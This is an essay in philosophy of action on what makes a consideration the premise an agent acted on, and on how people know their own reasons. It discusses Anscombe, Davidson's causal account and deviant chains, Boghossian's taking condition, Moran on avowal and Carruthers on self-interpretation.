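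Anscombe resisted giving the first person so large a role. She imagined a woman telling a man that she wants a message to reach someone by four o'clock and that it won't unless he takes it. The woman hands him the message without another word, and he goes. Anscombe thought he draws the conclusion by acting, although the end is the woman's. Small finds it more likely that he has an end of his own, such as keeping his job. Wee reports that Kenny said much the same about a slave who obeys his master.

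On their reading, the messenger does reason from a want, but the want is the woman's. If she stopped caring about the message, he could stay where he was and still keep his job, so by the test from the psychiatrist case, her want is one of his premises.

### The case for letting the want in

Some philosophers separate the agent's ends from her premises less sharply. Small says that Michael Bratman and John Broome think practical reasoning typically starts from an intention as well as ending in one. In Broome's version, someone intends an end, believes that it won't come about without a certain means, and believes that taking the means is up to her. She then forms an intention to take that means.

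This view is attractive because, if reasoning takes a person from some states of mind to others, the farmer's intention to buy a cow is one of the states she starts from. If we left it out, we could not explain why her belief about Hereford made her get into the car.

But starting from an intention is different from starting from the fact that one has it. On Bratman and Broome's view, the farmer need not think "I intend to buy a cow" and treat that as evidence or a ground. Anscombe also thinks reasoning begins with an objective, so her disagreement with them is largely about whether the objective counts as part of the reasoning. She and Broome differ more clearly over the man with the tripe, because his means is not necessary to his end.

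Hunter's *Lacking, Needing, and Wanting* offers a more direct challenge. Hunter holds that to want something is simply to need it and lack it. In this sense a wheel can want grease, and Sarah, who is short of protein, can want protein without knowing it. On this view, practical reasoning can start from knowledge of a want, because once Sarah knows she wants protein, she can act on that fact as she can on any other. If she eats a steak to get some protein, her reasons include both the fact that she wants protein and the fact that steak contains it.

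Dennis Stampe objected that someone who starts from the proposition that they want something is only reasoning about their desires. Hunter replies that all reasoning is about facts, and that facts about what we want naturally concern us when we are deciding what to do.

Part of this dispute is about the word "want". In Hunter's example, Sarah is buying a computer because she believes hers is broken, but in fact it works or her wife has already bought her a new one. Hunter says that Sarah only thinks she wants a computer. Most people would say that she wants one, unaware that she doesn't need it. If we replace "I want protein" with "I lack protein that I need", Anscombe's side has little to object to. Alvarez explicitly allows the premise that the agent lacks some good.

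Another of Hunter's examples seems to help Anscombe. Sarah, a soccer coach, knows that she wants more training, in the sense that she lacks training a good coach needs. The courses would take up her weekends and interfere with her family life, so she gives up coaching. Hunter uses the example to show that a person can respond to a want by removing it instead of satisfying it, and that knowing about the want does not by itself dispose her to do either.

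But if the fact that Sarah wants training is a reason for both responses, something else has to explain why she quits, presumably that she cares more about her family life than about being a good coach. Her family life is then her end, and her want for training is one of the facts she takes into account in pursuing it. Hunter agrees that when people act to get what they want, the want also sets the goal of the action. He could add that Sarah's choice settles which response she makes. Either way, her knowledge that she wants training does not set the goal of her action, as an end does.

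### What "because I wanted to" tells a listener

Suppose someone asks the farmer why she drove to Hereford. "Because I wanted a Jersey cow," she says. If she went there to buy one, her answer is true and useful, but it states her end, not a premise. The listener learns that she thought the market had good Jerseys only by asking why she chose Hereford. She would be right about her end even if the market had no good Jerseys.

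The psychiatrist's patient might explain her appointment by saying, "Because I wanted to kill my parents." Her sentence has the same form as the farmer's, but hers states a premise. A listener who assumed that people always cite wants as ends would badly misunderstand her.

An answer of this form can also be nearly uninformative. If the farmer says that she went to Hereford because she wanted to go there, the listener learns little he could not have guessed from seeing her go on purpose. Hunter says that once we know Sarah is eating her steak knowingly and by choice, it is unclear what we add by saying that she also wants to be eating it.

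A farmer who gives her premises need not be recalling thoughts she had. Anscombe thought that practical reasoning set out in full would be absurd as a description of psychological processes. She took it to describe an order of means and ends in the action. The quality of the market's cows could be the farmer's premise even if she reached for her car keys as soon as she heard about the market.

She can also be wrong about her end and her premises separately. If she went to meet a friend, "I wanted a Jersey cow" misstates her end. If she did go for a cow, but chose Hereford because a neighbour had promised her a low price there, "I went because the market has good Jerseys" misstates her premise but not her end. Seeing her come home with a cow would support what she says about her end, but would not show why she picked Hereford.

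## What makes a consideration the one an agent acted on?

People often have more than one good reason for what they do. In an example from Schumann's *Practical reasoning as normative reasoning* (2014), Peter volunteers for the army and says he did it out of patriotism, but others suspect he did it for the good pay. Suppose he believed that his country needed soldiers and that the army paid well, and considered each a good reason to enlist, but enlisted only for the pay. Then, of these two beliefs, only the one about pay was an operative premise.

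Philosophers have tried to explain this difference by what the agent was thinking, by what caused the action, and by what the agent took to support it.

### What was on the agent's mind

Thinking about a consideration while acting is neither sufficient nor necessary for it to be one's premise. Peter might see a flag in the recruiting office and think of his country's need for soldiers, but still sign for the money. He might also have looked up the salary a month earlier and sign for the money while thinking only about lunch.

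We could count earlier thoughts too, but people do many things on purpose without ever spelling out why. Small quotes Anscombe's remark that a person would very rarely go through such steps as "I am a human" and "Lying on a bed is a good way of resting". People still lie down to rest. Anscombe thought that whenever people act with an intention, their action has the order of means and ends that practical reasoning describes. Her main example is a man pumping water.

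### The man at the pump

*Anscombe's Intention*, from God and the Good Life, reproduces a passage in which Anscombe describes a man pumping water into the cistern that supplies a house with drinking water. Someone has contaminated the source with a slow poison whose effects nobody notices until it is too late for a cure. The people in the house control a great state, are exterminating the Jews and may be planning a world war. The poisoner hopes that good people will take power once those in the house are dead, and has told the man at the pump all this. Anscombe adds that the man's moving arm casts an odd shadow on a rockery and that the pump clicks out a rhythm.

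Small picks out four descriptions of what the man is doing intentionally:

- He is moving his arm up and down.
- He is pumping.
- He is filling the cistern with poisoned water.
- He is poisoning the people in the house.

In Anscombe's example, a man moves his arm to pump water, pumps to fill a house's cistern, and fills the cistern to poison the people who live there. If we ask why he is doing any of the first three, he can answer with the next. If we ask why he is clicking out a rhythm with the pump, he will probably say that he hadn't noticed it. Anscombe holds that moving his arm, pumping, filling the cistern and poisoning the people are four descriptions of one action. The order of these descriptions also reveals his premises, such as that pumping will fill the cistern and that the water in it will kill whoever drinks it.

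The man may be thinking about his sore shoulder while he pumps. But Small stresses that the order is more than a line of thought he could have had. He knows that he is pumping in order to poison these people, and in that sense he thinks it, even if he never puts it into words. Anscombe calls this practical knowledge because he has it without observing himself. When he answers our questions, he is neither working out his reasons for the first time nor repeating something he had been saying to himself.

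Candace Vogler has built on this idea. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions*, she thinks we should find the logic of practical reasons in the structure of actions, not in the workings of the mind. Someone making a salad has a reason to chop nuts because chopping them is a step towards the finished salad. If she obsessively keeps chopping after the salad is done, the chopping is no longer rational.

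On this approach, Peter's premises depend on which larger undertaking his enlisting belongs to. According to Anscombe, someone does X in order that Y should happen only if he treats admitting that Y won't happen as incompatible with having that intention. Peter therefore cannot go on enlisting in order to earn money if he accepts that the army will not pay him, but he can if he learns that the army already has more recruits than it can use.

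This explains what follows from Peter's having one intention and not the other. But the same signature can be a step towards both earning a salary and defending the country, and Peter knows this. Likewise, if the man at the pump were also earning a wage, he would know that his pumping served two ends, though he might be pumping for only one of them. We still need to know what makes one of the two available orders the one he is acting on.

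### Davidson's challenge

Davidson raised this problem in his 1963 paper, the first essay in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). A man might exercise, want to lose weight and think that exercise would help, yet exercise only to please his doctor. Davidson thought that to get from "he exercised *and* he wanted to lose weight" to "he exercised *because* he wanted to lose weight", we must add that the reason caused the action.

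Davidson calls the relevant sort of cause a primary reason. It consists of a pro attitude, such as a desire, a taste or a sense of duty, towards actions of a certain kind, and a belief that one's action is of that kind. The belief must concern the action under a particular description. Suppose I flip a switch because I want to turn on the light, and unknowingly alert a prowler. Davidson counts this as one action, but my wanting light is my reason for flipping the switch, not for alerting the prowler.

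Some of Davidson's opponents held that a reason explains an action by fitting it into a familiar pattern, without causing it. Abraham Melden discussed a driver who raises his arm to signal as he approaches a turn, knowing that he ought to signal and how to do it. Davidson replied that this shows only that the driver had a reason to raise his arm. The scene would look much the same if he were waving to a friend.

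On Davidson's account, Peter's belief about the pay, together with his desire for money, caused him to enlist, while his belief about his country did not. Schumann, like Alvarez, holds that reasons are facts, and he objects that Davidson treats them as states of mind. But the causal account can allow that a premise is not a state of mind. It can say that Peter's premise is that the army pays well, and that this was his premise because his *believing* it helped cause him to enlist.

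Davidson later moved some way towards Anscombe's view of wants as well. In a 1978 essay, he discusses someone who adds sage to a stew to improve its taste. He suggests that her premise is something like "It is desirable to improve the taste of the stew", rather than that she wants to improve it, because the premise has to express her desire, not describe it.

Another objection was that causes involve laws, and there is no law that people who want money join the army. Davidson answered that a law must cover the two events under some description, but not necessarily the one we use. Suppose a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*. Nobody would look for a law connecting page-5 events with page-13 events. We can also be certain that a rock broke a window without being able to predict which blows will break which windows.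 Similarly, Peter may have joined because of the pay even though most people who would like the money don't join.

According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, many of Davidson's contemporaries were convinced that reasons could not cause anything. They thought that even "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" did not cite a cause of his kneeling. Davidson was mainly responsible for overturning that consensus, and many philosophers now regard his view that reasons can be causes as obvious.

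### Reasons that cause an action in the wrong way

Davidson himself found a serious problem for the view. He imagined a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. This want and belief so unnerve him that his hold loosens. They caused him to let go and would have given him a reason to do so, but he did not let go for that reason, or even intentionally.

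Philosophers call this sort of route from a reason to a movement a deviant causal chain. Peter's application could come about this way too. Suppose he is filling it in online, still undecided, and the thought of the money excites him so much that his finger slips onto the submit button. His belief about the pay has caused him to apply, but he has not acted on it.

Causal chains can also take an unintended course after the agent has acted. In an example that Davidson takes from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at his victim and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. We may doubt that he killed the victim intentionally without doubting why he pulled the trigger, so this sort of case is not a problem for an account of operative premises.

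Requiring the climber's want and belief to cause his action through a course of practical reasoning would be circular, because reasoning from a consideration to an action is what we were trying to explain. Adding another step, such as requiring that the want and belief first cause him to want to loosen his hold, does not help, because this new want might unnerve him just as the old one did. Davidson wrote that he despaired of spelling out how attitudes must cause an action if they are to be the agent's reasons for it. In the 1978 essay he still says only that they must cause it "in the right way", and calls the result incomplete and unsatisfactory.

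This is a real gap, but much of Davidson's challenge remains. The climber's case shows that causing an action is not enough to make a reason operative, but a reason may still have to contribute causally to be operative. If Peter's belief about his country played no part in causing him to enlist, it is hard to see how he could have enlisted because his country needed soldiers.

### Doing without causes

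Anscombe drew a stronger lesson from the climber example. In a reply that Singh quotes, she says that "any recognizable causal connexions would be 'wrong'", because we could always still ask whether the agent acted for the sake of the end. As Singh reads her, a reason is part of the structure of an action, not a separate thing that produces it. If I wave to get your attention, getting your attention is my end because I understand myself as doing that in waving. This understanding does not come first and then cause my arm to move, so there is no causal step between them that could go wrong.

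Singh notes that, according to Sarah Paul, views like Anscombe's face a similar problem of deviance. Peter's case is also awkward for them. Peter understands that by enlisting he will earn a salary and serve his country. Anscombe could say that he is enlisting *in order* to do only one of these things, which is true but is the difference we wanted to explain. She might reply that this difference has no deeper explanation. On Singh's reading, she thinks explanations of this kind do not reduce to any other, whereas Davidson thinks they are a type of ordinary causal explanation. Since Davidson never managed to complete the reduction, her position is not obviously worse than his.

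Schumann replies that to find out whether Peter acted from patriotism or for the pay, we consider whether he has been patriotic or greedy in the past, how he behaved in comparable situations, and what he does later when he has to choose between patriotism and money. He says we do not look for hidden mental causes, and concludes that Davidson's main objection fails.

Schumann is surely right about how people usually settle such questions, but a causalist can accept all of this as evidence about what caused Peter to enlist. That evidence can also mislead. If Peter was a greedy man who acted from patriotism only when he enlisted, his record would point to the wrong reason. Gilbert Ryle explained boasting from vanity by a general tendency to seek admiration, and Davidson mentions critics who made a similar objection, that a man may boast from vanity just once.

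In *Acting for a Reason*, Browne (2018) rejects the search for a general account of what it is to act for a reason. Drawing on Wittgenstein, he proposes to answer the question by describing particular examples. He also disputes the usual reading of Anscombe, and argues that neither she nor Wittgenstein was committed to the claim that a reason cannot be a cause.

### Taking a fact to support an action

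The causal answer leaves something out, as one of Browne's examples shows. Your friend comes to a crossroads, sees a sign pointing left and automatically turns left. A stranger who has never come across signposts sees a piece of wood with a tapered end, and it prompts him to turn left. Seeing the sign caused both of them to turn, but only your friend was following it. Browne suggests that a philosopher might say she took the sign as a reason to turn left and would think of her turn as a correct response to it.

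Philosophers have discussed a similar idea about beliefs. In *What is inference?*, Boghossian (2012) describes waking up and remembering that it rained last night. He combines this with his knowledge that if it rained, the streets are wet, concludes that they are wet, and chooses his shoes accordingly. A belief can also trigger another belief without any inference, so we need to know what makes this case an inference.

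Boghossian's proposal is called the taking condition. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, quotes it: "Inferring necessarily involves the thinker taking his premises to support his conclusion". The thinker must also draw the conclusion because he takes them to support it. Wright (2012) restates the matching definition, on which someone infers *q* from *p* when he judges that *q* because he takes the presumed truth of *p* to support *q*. The truth of *p* need only be presumed, because people can reason from false premises. Wright asks whether this defines coming to a conclusion rather than inference in general, since one can draw out the consequences of a supposition without believing any of them.

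Boghossian's account expressly leaves practical reasoning aside, but it is easy to imagine a version of it for action. Bridges (2023), in *Beyond 'Rationalism'*, thinks everyone should agree that an agent's reason is something she took to support what she did. Bridges adds that the reason shows what point the action had for her, or what she was trying to achieve.

Peter takes two considerations to support enlisting, the pay and his country's need, so taking alone does not identify the one he acted on. The second half of the condition has to do that, since he enlisted because he took the pay to support enlisting, not because he took his country's need to support it. This "because" looks very much like Davidson's, so the taking condition seems to add to the causal answer rather than replace it.

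It also does not entirely solve the problem of the climber. Suppose he is horrified to realise that the danger counts in favour of letting go, and this realisation makes his hands shake. He takes the danger to support letting go, and this causes him to let go, but he does not let go for that reason.

### The regress objection

The best-known objection to the taking condition goes back to a dialogue Lewis Carroll published in 1895. A tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but not its conclusion. Achilles gets it to accept a further premise, that if the first premises are true, the conclusion must be true. The tortoise then asks for another premise to connect this longer list with the conclusion, and so on without end.

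Peter could get stuck in the same way. Suppose that taking the pay to support enlisting means having a second belief, that the pay supports enlisting. If he has to reason from both beliefs, he must also take the two together to support enlisting, which requires a third belief. He would then need a fourth, and so on without end, so he would never enlist. But if the second belief plays no part in his reasoning, it is unclear why he needs it.

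Some philosophers reply that taking consists in following a rule. A person can follow a rule without treating it as one more premise, much as people who speak grammatically do not reason from the rules of grammar. But someone who follows a rule seemingly has to recognise that it applies to her case. If recognising this requires an inference, the regress begins again.

Others say that taking is an aspect of drawing the conclusion, not a separate state. On this view, Peter's taking the pay to support enlisting would consist in his enlisting on that ground. This stops the regress and comes close to Anscombe's account of waving. But taking then no longer helps to explain what it is to act on a ground, because the two are the same thing.

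Smithies would drop the taking condition. He argues that it cannot explain all the inferential knowledge we ordinarily credit ourselves with, and that we can understand inference without it, though he does not think it incoherent. In a later paper, Boghossian himself says that the rain example seems to involve no taking state, since the conclusion comes immediately, although an adult would be capable of the relevant thought.

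*Against Boghossian, Wright and Broome on inference* (2014) argues that any good account of inference should also explain an inferential counterpart to Moore's paradox. Moore's paradox is that "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" sounds absurd, although both halves could be true. An example of the counterpart might be "It rained last night, so the streets are wet, but the rain is no reason to think so."

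It would be similarly odd for Peter to say, "I'm enlisting because the army pays well, but that doesn't count in favour of enlisting." This suggests a modest version of the taking condition, on which an agent need only treat the consideration as a ground, without any extra belief that it supports the action. One way to treat it as a ground is to be ready to think again if it turns out to be false.

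Even the modest version should not require an agent to think he ought to do what he does. Davidson mentions a man with a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint, who never thinks it would be worth doing. If he finally gives in, he has acted on the consideration that this is a can of paint, although he does not think he ought to drink it.

### Causes that are not premises

The taking condition is most useful for separating premises from mere causes. Anscombe imagines asking someone why he knocked a cup off the table. He says, "I thought I saw a face at the window and it made me jump." Another person, asked why he killed a man, says, "He killed my father." Both mention an earlier event, but only the killer gives his reason. On Singh's account of Anscombe, a past event is a reason for revenge because the agent sees it as something bad and his own action as doing harm in return. The man who jumped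 does not see the face as counting in favour of knocking the cup off the table.

Fatigue can be a premise in an agent's reasoning or only a cause of what he does. If Peter is exhausted and signs a contract without reading it, his fatigue may explain why he didn't read it, though he never treated it as a reason not to. If he goes home to bed because he is tired, his tiredness is probably a premise. Fatigue might also affect which premises he reasons from, for example by making a steady salary look more attractive than it did that morning.

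An item's position on a table may also explain why someone chose it when their reasons did not favor it over the others. Bridges discusses Joseph Raz's view that our reasons usually support several options, none more strongly than the rest. Raz concluded that reasons alone cannot fully explain what we do, since something else must explain why we chose one option over another. Bridges disagrees, because what counts as a full explanation depends on what the listener wants to know. In his example, a woman drives downtown to get a haircut. The haircut explains why she drove there, although she could have taken the train. If someone wants to know why she didn't take the train, she can add that the train times were inconvenient, but her first answer might have been all they needed.

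The shopper who faces four identical pairs of stockings may reason that she needs a pair and that this one will do. Those premises support taking any of the four, and she may have taken the rightmost pair because of its position. In that case, position is a cause of her choice but not a premise, and leaving it out is not a flaw in her premises. But if, like Roberto in Bortolotti's example, she cites a brightness that played no part in her choice, her stated reason is not one of her actual premises.

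### Unspoken, habitual and overdetermined acts

If an agent had to think of a premise in order to act on it, your friend at the crossroads would have had no premise, since she turned without thinking about the sign. The causal answer allows that the sign may have been her reason, but does not explain how she differs from the stranger. The modest taking condition explains the difference. If she hears that pranksters have turned the sign round, she will probably think she has gone the wrong way, while the stranger will see no connection between this news and his route.

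Davidson, too, denied that acting intentionally always involves a process of reasoning. He required only that the agent have attitudes and beliefs from which he *could* have reasoned to the action, had he been aware of them and had the time, and that these caused the action in the right way. His account therefore depends on the causal requirement, since an onlooker can easily think of reasoning that someone could have gone through. A habit's cause may also lie far in the past. A woman who locks her door every night may have begun because of a burglary years ago. If she no longer cares about burglars and locks it out of routine, the burglary explains her habit but is not her premise tonight.

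An action is overdetermined when it has two causes, each of which would have been enough on its own. Suppose Peter had enlisted for both the pay and his country, and either would have been enough. On the causal answer, both considerations were operative, even though he would still have enlisted without one of them. On the taking condition, both were also premises, provided that he acted on each. What ran through his mind would not determine which considerations he acted on, since he might have thought of both, one or neither.

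A man may enlist in the army only for the pay. If the army had paid badly, he might have thought about his country and enlisted out of patriotism instead, but the pay was still what he acted on. So a consideration can be someone's premise even if he would have done the same thing without it. This complicates researchers' experiments, which often change or remove one consideration to see whether the choice changes.

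An operative premise seems to need both to cause the action and to be taken by the agent to support it, since neither is enough alone. The two also seem to need a connection that rules out the climber case, and nobody has yet explained that connection without circularity.

| Criterion | What it requires | Evidence that would bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| The consideration was on the agent's mind | She thought of it before or while acting | What she said or wrote while deciding, and what she remembers thinking |
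| It caused the action | Her believing it helped to bring the action about in the right way | Whether she acts differently when this belief changes and little else does, allowing for reasons in reserve |
| She took it to support the action | She treated it as a ground for acting, and acted because she did | Whether she reconsiders on learning that it is false or irrelevant, and whether she treats it as a ground in similar cases |

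## How do agents know their own reasons?

Anscombe imagines a man who goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Suppose both lists say "butter", but the man's basket contains margarine. The detective has made a mistake in his record and should correct it. The shopper's mistake is in what he bought, so changing "butter" to "margarine" on his list would not correct it.

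Philosophers now call this a difference in direction of fit. The detective's list should match what is in the basket, while the shopper should fill the basket to match the shopping list.

### Practical knowledge

Anscombe thinks that when people say what they are doing, their words work like a shopper's list, which sets out what to buy rather than recording what was bought. *Anscombe and Wittgenstein on Knowledge 'without Observation'* (Teichman 2022) quotes her example of someone who says to himself "Now I press Button A" while pressing Button B. In her view, "the mistake is not one of judgment but of performance". An onlooker who said that the person was pressing Button A would have got the facts wrong.

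Anscombe calls agents' knowledge of their own intentional actions practical knowledge. Following Aquinas, she describes it as "the cause of what it understands". A detective who follows a shopper knows about the butter because it is in the basket, but it is there because the shopper knew what he was buying.

Interpreters disagree about what "cause" means here. Teichman thinks an agent's knowledge causes the action in the ordinary sense. Schwenkler, in *Understanding 'Practical Knowledge'*, gives a different reading, using the example of Vashti, who is moving her hand to crack an egg for a soufflé, which she is making to give her daughter breakfast. On this reading, her understanding of how each step serves the next makes the steps parts of one action. Schwenkler adds that this understanding must guide what she does, so that she keeps checking that she is acting as she means to.

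Richard Moran, in *Anscombe on 'Practical Knowledge'* (2004), suggests that the shopping list fits an agent's knowledge of what he is going to do better than his knowledge of what he is doing now. A list can be a good plan even if the shops are shut, but nobody can know that he is buying butter if he isn't.

On Teichman's reading, the man at the buttons knows that he is pressing Button A even though he hits B, because others can correct only how he carried out the action, not his description of it. Ozaltun's *Practical Knowledge of What Happens* quotes John McDowell's opposing view that if someone's words are to express practical knowledge, "the saying needs to be true in the ordinary way". McDowell's view seems more natural, since the man knows which button he meant to press but only thinks he is pressing it.

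### Knowing without observing

Anscombe introduces knowledge without observation using the example of limb position. People can usually tell whether a knee is bent without looking, and they do not work it out from a tingle in the knee. She calls this knowledge because they can be wrong. But she does not think someone who says where he feels a pain is stating something he knows, because he cannot be mistaken about it.

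She extends the idea to intentional action. Someone hears a man moving about and asks what he is doing, and he answers, "Opening the window." He does not need to watch himself to know this, though he may use his eyes to find the latch, and he would be wrong if the window were stuck. Similarly, a man painting a wall yellow has to look at the wall to paint it well, but he does not learn by looking that he is painting it.

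Hanna Pickard has proposed that agents know what they are doing through their sense of their own bodies from the inside. Newstead (2009), in *Interpreting Anscombe's Intention §32ff*, replies that such feedback takes about 20 to 50 milliseconds to reach the brain, while a teacher who has planned what to write on the board knows what she is going to write before she moves. People also know what they are doing under broad descriptions, such as raising an arm, but usually don't know which muscles are contracting.

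Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, describes a well-known counterexample from Davidson in which someone tries hard to make ten carbon copies at once and does not know whether he has succeeded until he checks. If he has, he made ten copies intentionally without knowing it. Speaks accepts Kieran Setiya's weaker principle that anyone who acts intentionally is doing *something* that he believes he is doing. The copier at least believes that he is pressing hard on the paper.

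Schwenkler concedes that an agent's knowledge of what she is doing can rest on perception, but he thinks it is still practical because it helps bring the action about. This seems right. Vashti may need to look into the bowl to know that she has cracked the egg cleanly, but she is still directing what happens, not just watching it.

### From what to why

Anscombe has a good argument that practical knowledge often includes knowledge of one's reasons. In her example, a man at a pump explains why he is moving his arm by naming a larger action, pumping water. Millgram (2026), in *The Intention of Intention*, sums up her view as "the why is the what". So if the man knows without observation that he is pumping water, he already knows why he is moving his arm.

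An agent can know his reason without having put it into words beforehand. In one of Teichman's examples, a man on the stairs is asked whether he is going to fetch his camera. He says he is looking for the camera manual, because he is planning a long exposure. He can say this straight away even if no such sentence has crossed his mind.

But this kind of knowledge has limits. Speaks mentions people who act intentionally but deceive themselves about why, and sees no way for Anscombe's account to accommodate them. The woman who vacuums early to annoy her neighbour could be one of these people. She could hardly be wrong that she is vacuuming, but she might well be wrong about whether she is doing it out of spite.

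Knowing the answer to a "why" question without observation does not show that the answer gives a reason. Anscombe describes a man who knocked over a cup when he saw a face at the window. She thinks he knows, without observing any connection, that the face made him jump. But he did not reason from the face as a premise.

### Making up one's mind

Moran's *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), summarised in *Precis of Authority and Estrangement* (2004), gives an account of self-knowledge that applies to beliefs as well as actions. He starts from the familiar facts that people usually know what they believe, want or intend without consulting evidence about themselves, and that this makes others more inclined to take their word for it. On most other subjects, we would trust a speaker less if she had no evidence.

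Moran's explanation depends on distinguishing two kinds of question that people can ask about themselves. Someone who stops in a doorway and wonders "What was I about to do?" is asking a theoretical question, which she can answer only by discovering an intention she already had. If she wonders "What am I going to do now?", she is asking a deliberative question, which she answers by deciding. Moran describes these as the theoretical and deliberative stances a person can take towards herself. In the theoretical stance, she finds out about her own mind much as she might find out about someone else's.

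If a friend asks an agent whether she believes it will rain, she will probably look at the sky. She answers "Do I believe that it will rain?" the same way she would answer "Will it rain?", without considering any facts about herself. Philosophers call the first question transparent to the second, and Moran calls an answer reached this way an avowal.

Moran explains how someone can learn what she believes about the rain by studying the weather. In weighing the evidence for rain, she is making up her mind, so the view she reaches is the one she then holds. She needs no psychological evidence to know what she believes, because her belief is up to her in the sense that it depends on what she takes the reasons to show. This also explains her special authority about her own beliefs, since nobody else can settle what she thinks by considering the weather.

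Moran does not claim that logic guarantees transparency. Suppose a woman concludes from crime figures that her street is safe, yet she checks the locks four times a night. She may infer from this habit that some part of her still believes the street is dangerous. She can truthfully attribute that belief to herself, but she cannot avow it, because she has concluded that the street is safe. Moran thinks that if all our self-knowledge were like this, we would be alienated from our own minds.

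People should not always prefer the deliberative stance. Moran uses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a gambler who has resolved to stop. If the gambler only predicts his future behaviour from his record, he avoids the question of what to do. But if he refuses to look at his record because he has made up his mind, he ignores some important facts about himself. Someone can also keep switching between prediction and deliberation to escape the demands of both, which Moran considers one form of what Sartre called bad faith.

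### Does looking at the world reveal why one acted?

Transparency works well for beliefs but is harder to apply to reasons for action. Suppose Peter is deciding whether to join the army. He considers the pay and his country's need for soldiers, and decides to enlist for the pay. He can know his reason without observing himself, because he has just settled on it.

A year later, someone asks Peter why he enlisted. This is now a theoretical question in Moran's sense, since its answer depends on something that has already happened. But Peter may still answer it by considering the case for enlisting. He will then find good normative reasons, including his country's need for soldiers, whether or not he acted on them. This method would reliably tell him what he now thinks of enlisting, but it could lead him to confabulate about why he did it. He is especially likely to make this mistake if, like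 Bortolotti's shopper Swati, he hears the question as a request to justify his choice.

Even before he acts, Peter may not learn all his reasons by deliberating. He might sincerely conclude that his country's need is the best reason to enlist, but go to the recruiting office because of the pay. Moran's account covers attitudes that depend on a person's own view of the reasons, but what moves someone to act may not always depend on that view, as in the gambler's case.

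### Interpreting oneself

Peter Carruthers thinks that people know their own thoughts much as they know other people's. He defends this view in *The Opacity of Mind* (2011) and summarises it in *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive...* (2011). In his view, we use a single "mindreading" faculty to work out what anyone thinks, ourselves included, from sensory input. In our own case we have some extra material, such as inner speech and mental images, but we still have to interpret it. If the woman with the vacuum cleaner hears herself think "I'll be out all evening", she interprets these words as she would if her friend had said them aloud.

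Carruthers makes an exception for experiences. According to Alex Byrne's review of *The Opacity of Mind* (Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, 2012), Carruthers allows that we know without interpretation what we are seeing or imagining, and some of what we feel. His claim concerns judgments, decisions, beliefs and intentions, the states that matter most for practical reasoning.

Carruthers has an explanation for why people don't notice that they are interpreting themselves. We stay alert to deceit and hidden motives in other people, so we sometimes question what they really meant. When we interpret ourselves, he suggests, the mindreading faculty relies on a simple rule that if someone thinks she is in a certain mental state, then she is in it, so we accept our first interpretation without questioning it.

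His main argument comes from studies of confabulation, and he illustrates it with a type of cognitive dissonance experiment. Researchers get students who strongly oppose higher tuition fees to write an essay in favour of them. They lead some students to feel they had little choice, while others sign a statement that they are taking part freely. Afterwards, the students who feel they chose freely report much weaker opposition to the increase, and some even support it. The other students' reported views do not change, although their essays are typically just as good.

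Carruthers argues that the first group had not talked themselves into a new opinion, because if researchers first ask them how important the issue is, they call it unimportant and then report the same opposition as before. They seem to take the first opportunity to feel better about having freely done something bad. He concludes that they say whatever feels right, hear themselves say it, and take it to be what they think. If they had direct access to their real opinion, they would realise that they were lying, which should make them feel worse.

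Carruthers objects to the compromise view that people sometimes know their thoughts directly and sometimes interpret themselves, because nobody has given a principled account of when they do which. If direct access ever works, it should have worked for the students, who were answering a plain question about an ordinary opinion.

In a comment on Carruthers's essay, Fernández argues that the experiments show that self-knowledge is biased, but not that we know ourselves the way we know others, since we don't attribute opinions to strangers to make ourselves feel better. Carruthers answers that discomfort affects what the students say, but that they don't use it as evidence when interpreting what they said. This is a fair answer, but it makes the experiment less decisive, because the error begins with a choice of what to say.

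Fernández also remarks that he knows he believes there are no clowns on Jupiter, although he has done nothing he could interpret as evidence of that belief. Carruthers replies that a person asked about the clowns can retrieve the answer directly from memory. He says "There are none" because he believes it, and learns that he believes it by hearing himself. This reply concedes to Moran the important point that a speaker can express a belief without first finding out that he has it.

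Georges Rey offers what seems to be the best reply. He first observes that making mistakes does not show that someone lacks an ability. People shown playing cards very briefly often fail to notice a black heart, but nobody infers that they cannot see cards. The students may likewise have overlooked or suppressed an opinion they could have reported, especially since it made them uncomfortable.

Rey then argues that the evidence Carruthers allows us is too limited to explain what we know about our own minds. He describes lying awake with an ache in his leg, an advertising jingle and images of Paris running through his head, and a sudden memory of a minor encounter with a neighbour. He could be confident that he was looking forward to Paris, that he resented the neighbour and that he wanted the jingle to stop. An interpreter with only the images, the sounds and some knowledge of Rey's past would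 struggle to work this out. Rey proposes that the mind tags its states by type, as a computer marks files as documents or photographs.

Rey admits that he knows of no studies of how reliable people are in such situations, and the tags are a hypothesis. Still, his argument casts doubt on the view that we know our thoughts only through interpretation. It gives less support to the view that we know our reasons directly. Peter could learn from tags that he believes the army pays well and that he intends to enlist, but he would need something more to know that he formed the intention *because* of the belief.

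If Carruthers is right, people may still know themselves well. Byrne points out that someone who has to interpret herself may be right much more often than an outsider, for instance because she has far more evidence. Carruthers considers it an open empirical question whether people are more reliable about themselves than about others. Experiments are also needed to determine how accurately people explain their choices.

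His view is also compatible with first-person practical inference. In Byrne's example, someone reasons that the kettle is whistling, so the water is boiling. She can do this without knowing that she believes the kettle is whistling. Similarly, A can light the stove on the ground that the hut is cold, even if she can find out that this was her ground only by interpreting herself.

### Living up to a stated reason

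Moran and Carruthers both ask how a speaker could already be right when she describes her own mind. The philosopher Victoria McGeer holds that people are usually right about their own attitudes partly because they later act in ways that fit what they have said. If someone tells her friends that she cares about punctuality, they can hold her to it, and she may start leaving home earlier.

Stating a reason can have the same effect. Suppose Peter enlisted for the pay but tells everyone he did it for his country. Two years later, a private firm offers him twice his salary. By then he and his friends think of him as a patriot, and he turns the offer down because his country still needs soldiers. His patriotism is now an operative premise, perhaps only because he once claimed it was.

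It is hard to see how this could make it true that he *enlisted* out of patriotism, because what he does after enlisting cannot be among the considerations he reasoned from when he signed. He now serves because his country needs him, but his claim that he enlisted for that reason is still false.

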